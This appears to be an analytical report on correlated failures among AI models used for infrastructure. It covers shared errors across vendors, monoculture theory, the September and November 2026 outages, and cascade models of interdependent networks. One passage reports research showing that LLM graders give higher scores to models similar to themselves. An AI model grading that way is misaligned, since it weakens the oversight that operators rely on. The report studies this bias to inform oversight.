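The programmers had not copied each other, but some inputs are hard for everyone. The statisticians Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had built a theory on this idea, and Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies it to AI. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that two systems fail on input x, then

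P(both fail) = (average of a) × (average of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both models. In the earlier example of two unrelated models that struggle with the same unusual inputs, each fails on about 2% of all inputs. The first term is therefore 0.04%, and the covariance adds 0.47%, so the models fail together 13 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

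### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running programs. They used 69 combinations of five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs.

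The other 21 programs often failed together. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on about 115 inputs, but this happened on 429 (z = 29.2). Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, a program needs the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger.

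Using a different agent product did little to prevent programs from failing on the same inputs. Failures matched exactly in 34 of 52 pairs of faulty programs from the same product (65%) and in 87 of 158 pairs from different products (55%). A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles. Adding a second vendor offers little protection when every vendor may misread the same instruction, as the makers of California's solar inverters misread NERC's frequency table.

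Majority voting still helped because it removed errors made by individual bad programs, although it didn't remove errors that programs shared. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. Programs within each of the three languages also failed together on 419 inputs, so at least two members of the worst groups had probably made the circle mistake.

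Ron and colleagues used one specification and generated only one program per combination. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, 12 models and five languages. They compared the actual gain from voting with the gain expected if failures were independent. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, and across their groups of five it achieved 44% of the possible gain. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

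### Two models and ten questions

Programs either pass a test or fail it, but language models can also give different wrong answers. Suppose models X and Y each answer ten multiple-choice questions with four options per question, and each gets six right.

| Questions | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Wrong | Wrong, with the same answer as X |
| 8 | Wrong | Wrong, with a different answer from X |
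| 9 | Wrong | Right |
| 10 | Right | Wrong |

The simplest measure is the number of questions that both models get wrong. Here each model gets four of the ten questions wrong, and they share three of those errors. If their errors were independent, the expected number shared would be 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With so few questions, this is weak evidence of correlation, since two unrelated models with four errors each would share at least three about 12% of the time.

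Another measure is how often the models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Here they do so on two questions out of three, or 67%. If they picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match 33% of the time.

A third measure, called CAPA, compares all the answers and corrects for accuracy. X and Y give the same answer on seven questions, so their observed agreement is 0.7. Two independent models with this accuracy would both be right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and would agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × ⅓ = 0.053, which makes 0.413 in total. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the largest possible excess:

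(0.7 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413) = 0.49

Zero means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, while this example treats the models as certain of their answers.

### Shared errors across vendors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the second measure to two public leaderboards based on multiple-choice questions about academic and professional subjects.

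| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed on wrong answers more often than expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. Pairs of accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

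Customers also can't always tell from a vendor's name what they are buying. A Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of those cases. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure called CAPA and applied it to 130 models' answers to two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was further above zero, the level expected by chance, in the more accurate groups. For scale, the similarity between two small models, Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, was 0.04 in their basic versions and 0.17 after instruction tuning,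 the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests.

Using one model to check another also protects an operator less when the two models are similar. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

Joint failures can become less common even as models become more similar. Two weak models that are each wrong 40% of the time and share half their errors fail together on 20% of questions. Two better models that are each wrong 5% of the time and share 90% of their errors fail together on 4.5%. The beta factor is higher for the second pair, but customers are better off. Higher similarity mostly reduces the benefit of adding a second vendor.

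### Measurements on current models

The models in those two studies are now old, but researchers have found the same pattern in newer ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, ran 38 models five times on each question from ten sets of tests. Models choose some wrong options more often than others, so the researchers used a stricter baseline, estimating each pair's chance agreement from the wrong answers of the other 36 models. Pairs still agreed more than this baseline predicted, by an average of about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

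They also found a simple way to look for less similar pairs. They collected the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how many patterns each pair's texts shared. On the separate test questions, the pairs that shared the most patterns had an average excess of 0.167, compared with 0.086 for those that shared the fewest. An operator choosing a backup model could run this check without access to either model's internals. However, even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

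All these figures compare models two at a time. A regulator also needs to know how often every vendor's model fails at once, which pairwise figures cannot determine. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong, and each pair of models shares exactly one error. If the models miss questions 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 1 and 4 respectively, they all fail on question 1. If they instead miss 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3, they never all miss the same question.

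*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) directly measured how often models make errors together, using up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Task | Questions | Questions that every model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, free answer | 330 | 17 (5.2%) |
| Difficult programming problems (18 models) | 63 | 5 (7.9%) |
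| Graduate science, multiple choice | 130 | 0 |
| Graduate science, free answer | 79 | 10 (12.7%) |

On the mathematics questions, a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted a joint failure rate of only about 2%. The 79 science questions in the last row produced no joint failures when asked as multiple choice. Models can guess from the listed answers, and in a large pool at least one usually guesses right. Most infrastructure tasks don't list possible answers, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all vendors fail together. The counts are small, and a few mistaken answer keys among the 17 mathematics questions would noticeably change the rate.

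Chen also found that adding vendors can make answers worse. On a hard test, majority votes among three models were on average ten percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because weaker models outvoted it. When he used models of similar quality, a group of three different models beat three answers from the best model by about 2.7 points.

Forecasting is closer to what a grid or phone company might use a model for. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, but that figure comes from earlier research. Part of the correlation is also unavoidable, because every sensible forecast misses in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

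Not every pair of models showed strongly correlated errors. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini scored highest on a set of 62 questions, and the correlation between their errors was only 0.12. The errors of several weaker models were more strongly correlated. With so few questions, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.36. Still, this suggests that an operator should test the pair of models it plans to buy instead of relying on an average correlation.

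### Harm without a sudden failure

Economists and computer scientists use the term algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even without the sudden shock that people usually worry about, like a disease that destroys a single crop.

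In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. A firm can rank the candidates itself, with some error, or use a shared algorithm that makes fewer errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second candidate on the same list, which may be wrong. If it had made its own list, it would have judged the remaining candidates independently. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other firm does, but the two together hire worse people than if neither had used it.

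For example, suppose two firms are hiring from three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. Each pair in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 if the ranking is a firm's own and by 0.46 if it is the algorithm's. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 59.8% of the time, against 57.1% for a firm. Both firms adopt it, and the average total value of their hires falls from 2.48 to 2.47.

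That loss is about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market, sets an upper limit on the possible loss and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. The result also depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Two grid operators that forecast demand in different regions don't compete in this way, so the theorem has little bearing on them. The theorem might be more relevant if many companies' AI systems chose the same cheap hour to charge their batteries.

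Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. Their paper, *Picking on the Same Person*, examined whether shared components such as training data make this more likely. Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. All three would reject one good applicant in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten if they used the same model. As with the 100 operators' tools, checking one lender at a time would not show the difference.

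Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés. Twenty firms with the same job description each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If each firm had instead chosen its quarter independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm picked one of 20 language models at random, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. The simulation also showed a benefit when every firm used the same model and each could hire only one person. The applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because those the model ranked highest had several offers to choose from.

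### How well the results carry over to infrastructure

An obvious limitation of these tests is that none involved running a power grid or a phone network. Exam questions also don't show whether errors would happen at the same time. Two models that misread the same unusual input cause a correlated failure in service only if their operators encounter that input at about the same time. A heatwave or widespread storm can cause this, but one customer's badly worded complaint can't. Shared errors are therefore a weaker cause of simultaneous failure than a shared data centre, where an outage can cut off every customer at once, regardless of what they asked.

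Difficult questions increase the overlap in models' errors, but the overlap is still real. If two operators' forecasts both fail in a heatwave because heatwaves are hard to predict, their customers suffer just the same. Difficulty affects the remedy, though, because a third vendor's forecast would probably fail too. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain why better models are more alike.

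Wrong answer keys are a more serious problem, because models that agree on the true answer then appear to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a science question to which every model answered D, although the answer key listed B. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000, and on one of those questions they all chose the same wrong answer from nine possible wrong answers. Even if the keys to all 160 questions were wrong, those questions would account for under 3% of the errors of a model that scores 50%, and about 9% of the errors of a model that scores 85%. Bad keys therefore cannot explain most of the overlap that Kim and colleagues measured, but they may exaggerate the rise in similarity among the best models.

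Operators also rarely use a model unmodified. They may fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own records and add rules and filters. Fine-tuning on different records could make two models less alike, but none of these experiments tested that in infrastructure. Goel and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models more alike, possibly because developers use similar training data. Ron and colleagues tested five agent products that combined their models with different tools, and many of the products' programs still failed on identical inputs.

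Simple safeguards look more promising. A rule that rejects any forecast more than 30% above or below demand at the same hour last week does not depend on what a model learned in training, though it misses smaller errors. Ghanem makes a similar point about software. Vendors often train on much of the same public text, so switching vendors removes only some of what two models have in common, while a check based on fixed rules or mathematical proof can catch the errors it covers whichever model made them.

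### What a test on infrastructure tasks would need

A useful test would give several vendors' systems the same real cases, such as past demand, equipment alarms or network faults, whose outcomes engineers had already checked. The cases should be newer than the models' training data, so that no model has already seen the answers. The test should run each system as operators do, with its instructions, tools, filters and fallback.

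Scoring would have to reflect the direction of each error and the harm it could cause. Two forecasts that are both 1% too low are harmless, but two that miss the same evening peak by 10% could use up the grid's reserve. Researchers would need to report how often all systems fail together, as well as how often pairs do. They would also need to report storms and heatwaves separately, since a yearly average would hide a few dangerous days.

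The test needs many cases because good systems seldom fail. If two systems each fail on 1% of 10,000 cases, we would expect one joint failure if their failures were independent. If a tenth of each system's failures had a shared cause, we would expect about 11, enough to tell the difference. Ten thousand hourly forecasts cover nearly 14 months, but 48 bad hours in one heatwave are closer to one independent case than to 48. The test would therefore need records from many regions or years.

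It would also need a comparison with operators' current methods. Human engineers who trained on the same manuals share mistakes too, as the students did in 1986, so replacing them with AI increases correlation only if the models share more mistakes than the engineers do. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend such baselines and suggest starting in simulation, then gradually exposing real operations to the risk. Infrastructure operators could do this by running a second vendor's system alongside the first without acting on its output, and recording every case in which both were wrong. They would have to repeat the comparison after major updates to either model.

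## The outages of September and November 2026

A second AI model only works as a backup if it is running when the first one stops. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed within an hour and a half. In mid-November, Microsoft's email, US air traffic control and several large banks had failures within a few days of each other. Many people suspected a common cause both times. A single problem probably caused two of the three September failures, but the evidence for a common cause in November is much weaker.

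### The morning of 3 September

Online services announce faults on public status pages, and trackers such as IsDown and Pulsetic keep copies. The table gives times in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

| Service | Failure began | Failure ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
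| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 15:17 or 16:55 | A "routing error" |

The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. Anthropic posted its first notice at 13:26 and announced at 13:41 that it had identified the cause, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Customers got "Overloaded" errors, which usually mean there are too few servers for the number of requests. By 15:25 every affected model except Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had recovered.

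The times of OpenAI's outage are less certain because the sources differ. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports a routing error from about 14:43, a fix at about 15:17 and then a second period of errors. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists the first notice at 14:58, the fix at 15:50 and the end at 16:55. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) lists the same first notice and fix at 14:43 and 15:17. OpenAI may have corrected the times afterwards to show when the fault began.

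The length of the overlap depends on when ChatGPT recovered. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from 14:43 until Claude recovered at 16:16. That assumes ChatGPT stayed faulty throughout. If the 15:17 fix worked for most users, the main overlap was only 34 minutes.

A company that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup had no working model while both were down. CircleID points out that separate failures in the same window can hurt such a company about as much as a shared one. A regulator still needs to know whether the failures had a common cause, because a shared data centre could cause another joint outage much sooner than chance would.

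### Did Claude and Grok share a data centre?

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", the companies that rent its computers. It named neither the partners nor the cause, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI. In May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that this capacity equals about 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

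Claude depended on a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis, SpaceXAI had an outage in Memphis, and the errors at Claude and Grok began seven minutes apart. This is good circumstantial evidence of a shared cause, but it has gaps. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, so the apology may not have been meant for Anthropic.

The other gap is that Grok should be running somewhere else if Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Elon Musk as saying that SpaceXAI had moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer site in the same area, before the lease. Musk was talking about training, and Grok may answer its users from different computers. But if Grok did not run in Colossus 1, a fault confined to that building could not have stopped both services, and something both sites rely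 on, such as a power supply, network link or control software, would have had to fail.

Claude's recovery is consistent with Anthropic losing one of several infrastructure suppliers. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Most of the affected Claude models were back more than an hour and a half before Grok, and Anthropic may have achieved this by moving their work to other data centres. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a move or name any outside provider.

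The public evidence therefore shows that Claude and Grok both relied on SpaceXAI's computers. The Memphis outage probably hit both, but the evidence doesn't show that they shared a building.

A bank that bought Claude and Grok to avoid depending on one vendor might not have thought to check whether they shared infrastructure, since the two companies compete. The lease was public, but a bank that checked once a year could miss it. The Next Web reports that Musk described it as running for 180 days, with either side able to cancel at 90 days' notice.

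### Azure, displaced users and Cursor

Before SpaceXAI's apology, some suspected Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, of causing the outage. Schoon noted in *It’s not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down* that reports of Azure outages were rising and that all three AI companies use Azure. ITPro then found that Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud had reported no downtime that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

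Only Cloudflare issued an outright denial. The cloud companies had listed no incident on their public status pages, which might leave out a fault that affected a few large customers. But the only evidence of a fault at Azure was a rise in complaints. Complaints about Google's Gemini also rose that morning, and Google did not confirm an outage.

ITPro also describes a theory, discussed by users on X, that people overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it when Claude and Grok went down. This would be a cascade, like roaming phone customers bringing down a second network. The timing fits, because ChatGPT failed more than an hour after the other two. OpenAI's systems can also fail from overload. In an earlier incident, OpenAI found that a brief fault had exposed a lack of spare capacity in the system that authorises ChatGPT requests. Automatic retries then added to the load and kept the service from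 recovering.

OpenAI, however, attributed its September outage to a routing error. IsDown recorded users seeing "HTTP 404" messages, which mean that a page cannot be found. An overloaded server would more typically return a message that it is busy, as Claude's did. OpenAI had also caused a similar failure itself in July, when a change to its routing sent too much traffic to a small part of its capacity and made ChatGPT's website unreliable for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026).

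Both accounts could be partly right. A surge of new users might have exposed an existing routing fault, or engineers might have made a mistake while trying to make room for them. OpenAI's traffic figures for the 73 minutes between Grok's failure and its own would do much to settle this. If traffic was normal for a Thursday morning, it would be hard to defend the idea that displaced users contributed to OpenAI's outage.

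Cursor, a coding tool that uses other companies' models, also failed. Schoon reports that Cursor attributed its outage to those at Grok and Claude. This was also a cascade, but it passed from suppliers to their customer rather than between competitors. Cursor's users could lose the tool because of a failure at a data centre in Memphis, even if they had no contract with Anthropic or SpaceXAI.

It is still unclear what broke in Memphis, which partners it affected, whether it was Anthropic's "infrastructure issue", and whether displaced users contributed to ChatGPT's failure.

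### How often chance would do this

Outages at AI companies are common, as *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted on the day of the outage, but it is unusual for all three to fail at once. A rough calculation shows how unlikely this would be if the failures were independent.

First, it needs a rate for each service:

- **Claude:** IsDown lists incidents on 3 August, 20 August and 2 September, and Pulsetic lists others on 5 August, 13 August and 24 August. That is at least six days out of the 31 before the outage, or 0.19 incidents a day.
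- **OpenAI:** Pingoru's *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) counts 79 incidents between April and late October in the service that connects other companies' software to OpenAI's models. That is 0.38 a day. The calculation assumes that ChatGPT has incidents equally often.
- **Grok:** International Business Times' *Grok Service Outages Spark Frustration in 2026* (2026) mentions outages in January, March and early April. One a month, or 0.033 a day, is a guess based on those reports, and probably too low.

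If incidents at two services start at random, at average rates of a and b per day, an incident at one will start within w days of an incident at the other about 2wab times a day. The formula includes a factor of 2 because either service can fail first. For three services with rates a, b and c, incidents at all three will start within w days of each other about 3w²abc times a day. For a window of 90 minutes, w is 0.0625.

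| Services | Incidents on the same day | Incidents starting within 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and OpenAI | Every 16 days | Every three and a half months |
| Claude and Grok | Every five months | Every three and a half years |
| All three | Every 16 months | Every 95 years |

Two AI services having trouble on the same day is therefore weak evidence against chance. Three starting within 90 minutes seems to be very strong evidence, but the estimate that this would happen by chance once every 95 years depends heavily on the assumptions. If Grok fails once a week instead of once a month, the figure drops to 22 years. Failures may also cluster at certain hours, when engineers release changes and demand is high. If all incidents started within the same eight hours on weekdays, triple coincidences would be about 18 times as common, and with weekly Grok failures one would happen about every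 15 months. That assumption is too extreme, since at least two of Claude's six incidents began late at night in the United States, but the true figure could lie anywhere in between.

Measures of overlap between outages also depend on what counts as an incident. Pingoru's records show an OpenAI incident open for 54% of the hours in June but 1% in August. Anyone checking Claude's outages against OpenAI's status page in June would have found an overlap about half the time, even if the failures were unrelated. The severity labels do not help much, because the trackers list OpenAI's failure of 3 September as minor even though some people could not open ChatGPT.

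The calculation is more useful for comparing explanations. If the Memphis outage stopped both Claude and Grok, only ChatGPT's failure has to be a coincidence. The chance that an unrelated OpenAI incident begins within 90 minutes before or after a given moment is 2 × 0.0625 × 0.38, or about 5%. If all incidents fall in the same working hours, the chance is about 20%. A shared cause for two services plus an ordinary mistake at the third is therefore much more plausible than three separate accidents, and it doesn't require a hidden fault common to all three.

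Some striking combination of outages will occur by chance more often than the particular one in the table, because people notice whichever services happen to fail together and choose the time window afterwards. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes another combination, in which ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same morning in June 2024.

### Eight days in November

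The November failures were spread over days, and most of the organisations had little to do with one another.

| Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Email, the Teams messaging service and other office tools failed worldwide | A months-old bug, increased traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped nationwide for more than four hours on 13 November | A flood of network traffic that destabilised older equipment |
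| JPMorgan Chase | Some customers struggled to use banking services on 16 November | An internal software bug that delayed transactions with other banks |
| United Airlines | Departing flights were late on 16 November | A technology problem |

The Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) adds Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) to the list. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them, but Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing.

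Most of the experts who spoke to Walker (2026) for *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* saw no single cause. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb said the incidents had very little in common. The security technologist Bruce Schneier said people see patterns whether or not they exist. Fong-Jones did see a familiar kind of cascade within Microsoft, where the bug left too few servers for the traffic and the load overwhelmed them during recovery. That cascade explains why Microsoft's outage grew so large, but it does not connect Microsoft with the FAA or a bank.

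Figures from Downdetector, a website where people report faults, support both the alarm and the doubts. Americans sent it nearly six million reports in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. Yet the previous 30 days had seen only three major outages, when five is typical. The number of reports depends on how many people an outage affects and how worried they are, and email and banking outages affect a great many people. The number of major outages is more useful for investigating whether they had a common cause.

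Five major outages in 30 days is an average of 1.17 a week. If outages happen independently at that rate, about 11% of weeks, or roughly six a year, will have three or more. By this calculation, chance alone could explain a cluster like November's, although few of those weeks would include a nationwide halt to flights.

### A rush to patch

Some reports do link the outages, though not through a shared supplier. AI models now find security flaws in software very quickly, so companies are racing to fix them before attackers use similar models to exploit them, and a hurried fix can break something else. In *'A failure of implementation'*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's office said badly implemented patches of this kind were linked to the banks' outages and to the failure of an internal communications system at the NSA. Forlini also cites a *Washington Sun*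 report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same.

Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, blamed a "deluge of patches" for some of the recent outages. Arora has a commercial interest in the subject because his company sells protection against attacks, but Steinhauer gave a similar account of the workload.

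The link is much weaker for Microsoft and the FAA. Microsoft's defect was in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer, and the company's explanation does not link the fix to a flaw found by AI. The FAA blamed old equipment. Fong-Jones rejected the theory outright and called the outages a decades-old kind of failure that had nothing to do with AI-written code. The Downdetector count is also evidence against the view that the rush is causing major outages in general, because a rush under way since at least October should have raised the number over 30 days. The rush could still have caused many smaller outages.

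If the theory is right for the banks, their failures were correlated without a shared component, because the same pressure raised every bank's risk during the same period while each bank made its own mistake. Suppose two organisations each have an outage on 1% of days in normal times and on 5% during a rush, and that rushes take up a tenth of the year. Their average rate is 1.4%. They would fail on the same day about 1.7 times as often as two independent organisations with that average rate. If they instead shared a component that caused half of their failures, they would fail together about 36 times as often as the independent pair. A shared pressure can cause many outages in the same month, but it is much less likely to stop everyone in the same hour.

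Buying from different vendors does not relieve this pressure. More time for testing would help, but it would leave known flaws open for longer. Steinhauer compares the choice to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the old flaws.

However, if several banks install the same vendor's faulty patch, they do share a component, as CrowdStrike's customers did in 2024. A bank could truthfully say "We were applying a security patch" whether or not other banks had installed the same one, so a regulator would need to know which patch it was.

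### What incident reports would have to contain

Public records of the September outages contain too little detail to separate these explanations, and some of the records are wrong. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-generated entry in it, treats the failures as one event. It includes Gemini and describes the disruptions as confirmed by the companies, although Google had confirmed nothing. A researcher who counted such entries would record one failure across four companies, when there may have been a shared failure at two companies and a separate one at a third.

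A few more facts from each company would do a lot better.

| What to report | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| The name of each supplier and site involved | Whether Claude and Grok lost computers in the same building |
| When the fault began, when staff noticed it and when most users had service again | Whether three AI services were down together for 34 minutes or 93 |
| Traffic in the hours before the failure | Whether users of Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT |
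| The last change before the failure, and the reason for it | Whether a bank was installing an urgent patch, and whose |
| Which business customers lost service | Whether SpaceXAI's "compute partners" included Anthropic |

Companies can already produce most of this information. OpenAI (2026) published a detailed account of an outage on 23 July 2026. An infrastructure provider's maintenance system had wrongly removed network routes, which cut off traffic to and from one region. The provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic then caused a second wave of errors. The account gives times, causes and remedies, but not the provider's name. OpenAI (2025) likewise blamed an outage in November 2025 on "an upstream third-party networking provider". If a bank and a hospital each filed a report like that, a regulator could not tell whether they meant the same provider.

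Leaving names out can be reasonable, because contracts may forbid disclosure and a public list of who depends on which data centre would help attackers. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid most of that problem. Both suppliers and customers would have to report, because a customer may know only that its rented servers stopped. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear cause companies cannot judge how concentrated their dependence is or how likely a failure is to recur. Regulators cannot judge this without a clear cause either, but they at least could demand accounts from both suppliers and customers.

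A regulator would also need every company to report its ordinary outages under one definition to calculate how often two services fail together by chance. Even the September outages probably didn't meet the EU AI Act's reporting threshold. A regulator could have settled the main question about 3 September without statistics if SpaceXAI had reported which partners were affected and Anthropic had reported which data centre it lost.

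## A model of failure spreading between dependent networks

When Cursor failed in September 2026 because Claude and Grok had failed, the damage went one way, from suppliers to a customer. Physicists have studied a more dangerous kind of cascade, in which two networks depend on each other and failures pass back and forth between them. In their best-known model, such a pair can collapse suddenly after a loss that either network could survive alone. A fault in a widely shared AI model could cause a loss of that size. The risk that real infrastructure would then collapse depends mainly on whether a power station or phone exchange stops when it loses the system that helps run it, and usually it keeps running.

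### One failure in six towns

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) takes its example from the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. Power stations need communication equipment to control them, and that equipment needs electricity.

The model has two networks, each made of nodes joined by links. Every node has a partner in the other network and fails if its partner fails. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest group of linked nodes in its own network. The nodes still working when failures stop spreading form the surviving connected part.

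Suppose six towns, A to F, each have a power station and a communication node. Power lines join the towns in the order A–B–C–D–E–F, and data cables join them in the order C–D–F–A–B–E. Then B's power station breaks down.

1. A's station was connected to the others only through B, so it stops too.
2. The communication nodes in A and B lose power. E's node was connected only through B, so it is cut off and stops.
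3. E's power station loses its controls and stops. This cuts off F's station, at the end of the power line.
4. F's communication node loses power. C and D are still connected in both networks, so nothing else fails.

Only two of the six towns still have power. Four would still have it if the power stations had not needed the communication nodes. Two more towns lost power because the two networks connect the towns differently, so a break that isolates one town in the first network can isolate another in the second.

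### Why the collapse is sudden

Buldyrev and colleagues solved the model for very large networks with links placed at random. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the fraction of nodes that survive the first shock, and S the fraction that end up in the surviving connected part.

In a single network, a node belongs to the surviving part if it survived the shock and has at least one link to another node in that part. The chance that it has no such link is e^(−kS), so

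S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

In a coupled pair, the node needs such a link in both networks, and the equations reduce to

S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The square makes the collapse sudden. When S is small, 1 − e^(−kS) is roughly kS. For a single network, the right-hand side is then about pkS, which can equal S even when S is tiny, as long as p is just above 1/k, so the connected part shrinks gradually to nothing as damage increases. For a coupled pair, the right-hand side is about pk²S², which is far smaller than S. With k = 4 and p = 0.6, a connected part containing 1% of the nodes could support only about 0.1%, so it would fall apart. Because small connected parts can't survive, a coupled pair has either a large one or none.

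The pair collapses when p falls below about 2.4554/k. Just above that threshold, the connected part still contains about 1.2564/k of the nodes.

With an average of four links per node, the threshold is 0.614, so the pair collapses after losing about 39% of its nodes. A single network with the same average survives until it has lost 75%.

| Nodes lost in the first shock | Still connected, single network | Still connected, coupled pair |
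|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

A regulator who had seen the pair survive a loss of 35% might reasonably expect a loss of 39% to be slightly worse.

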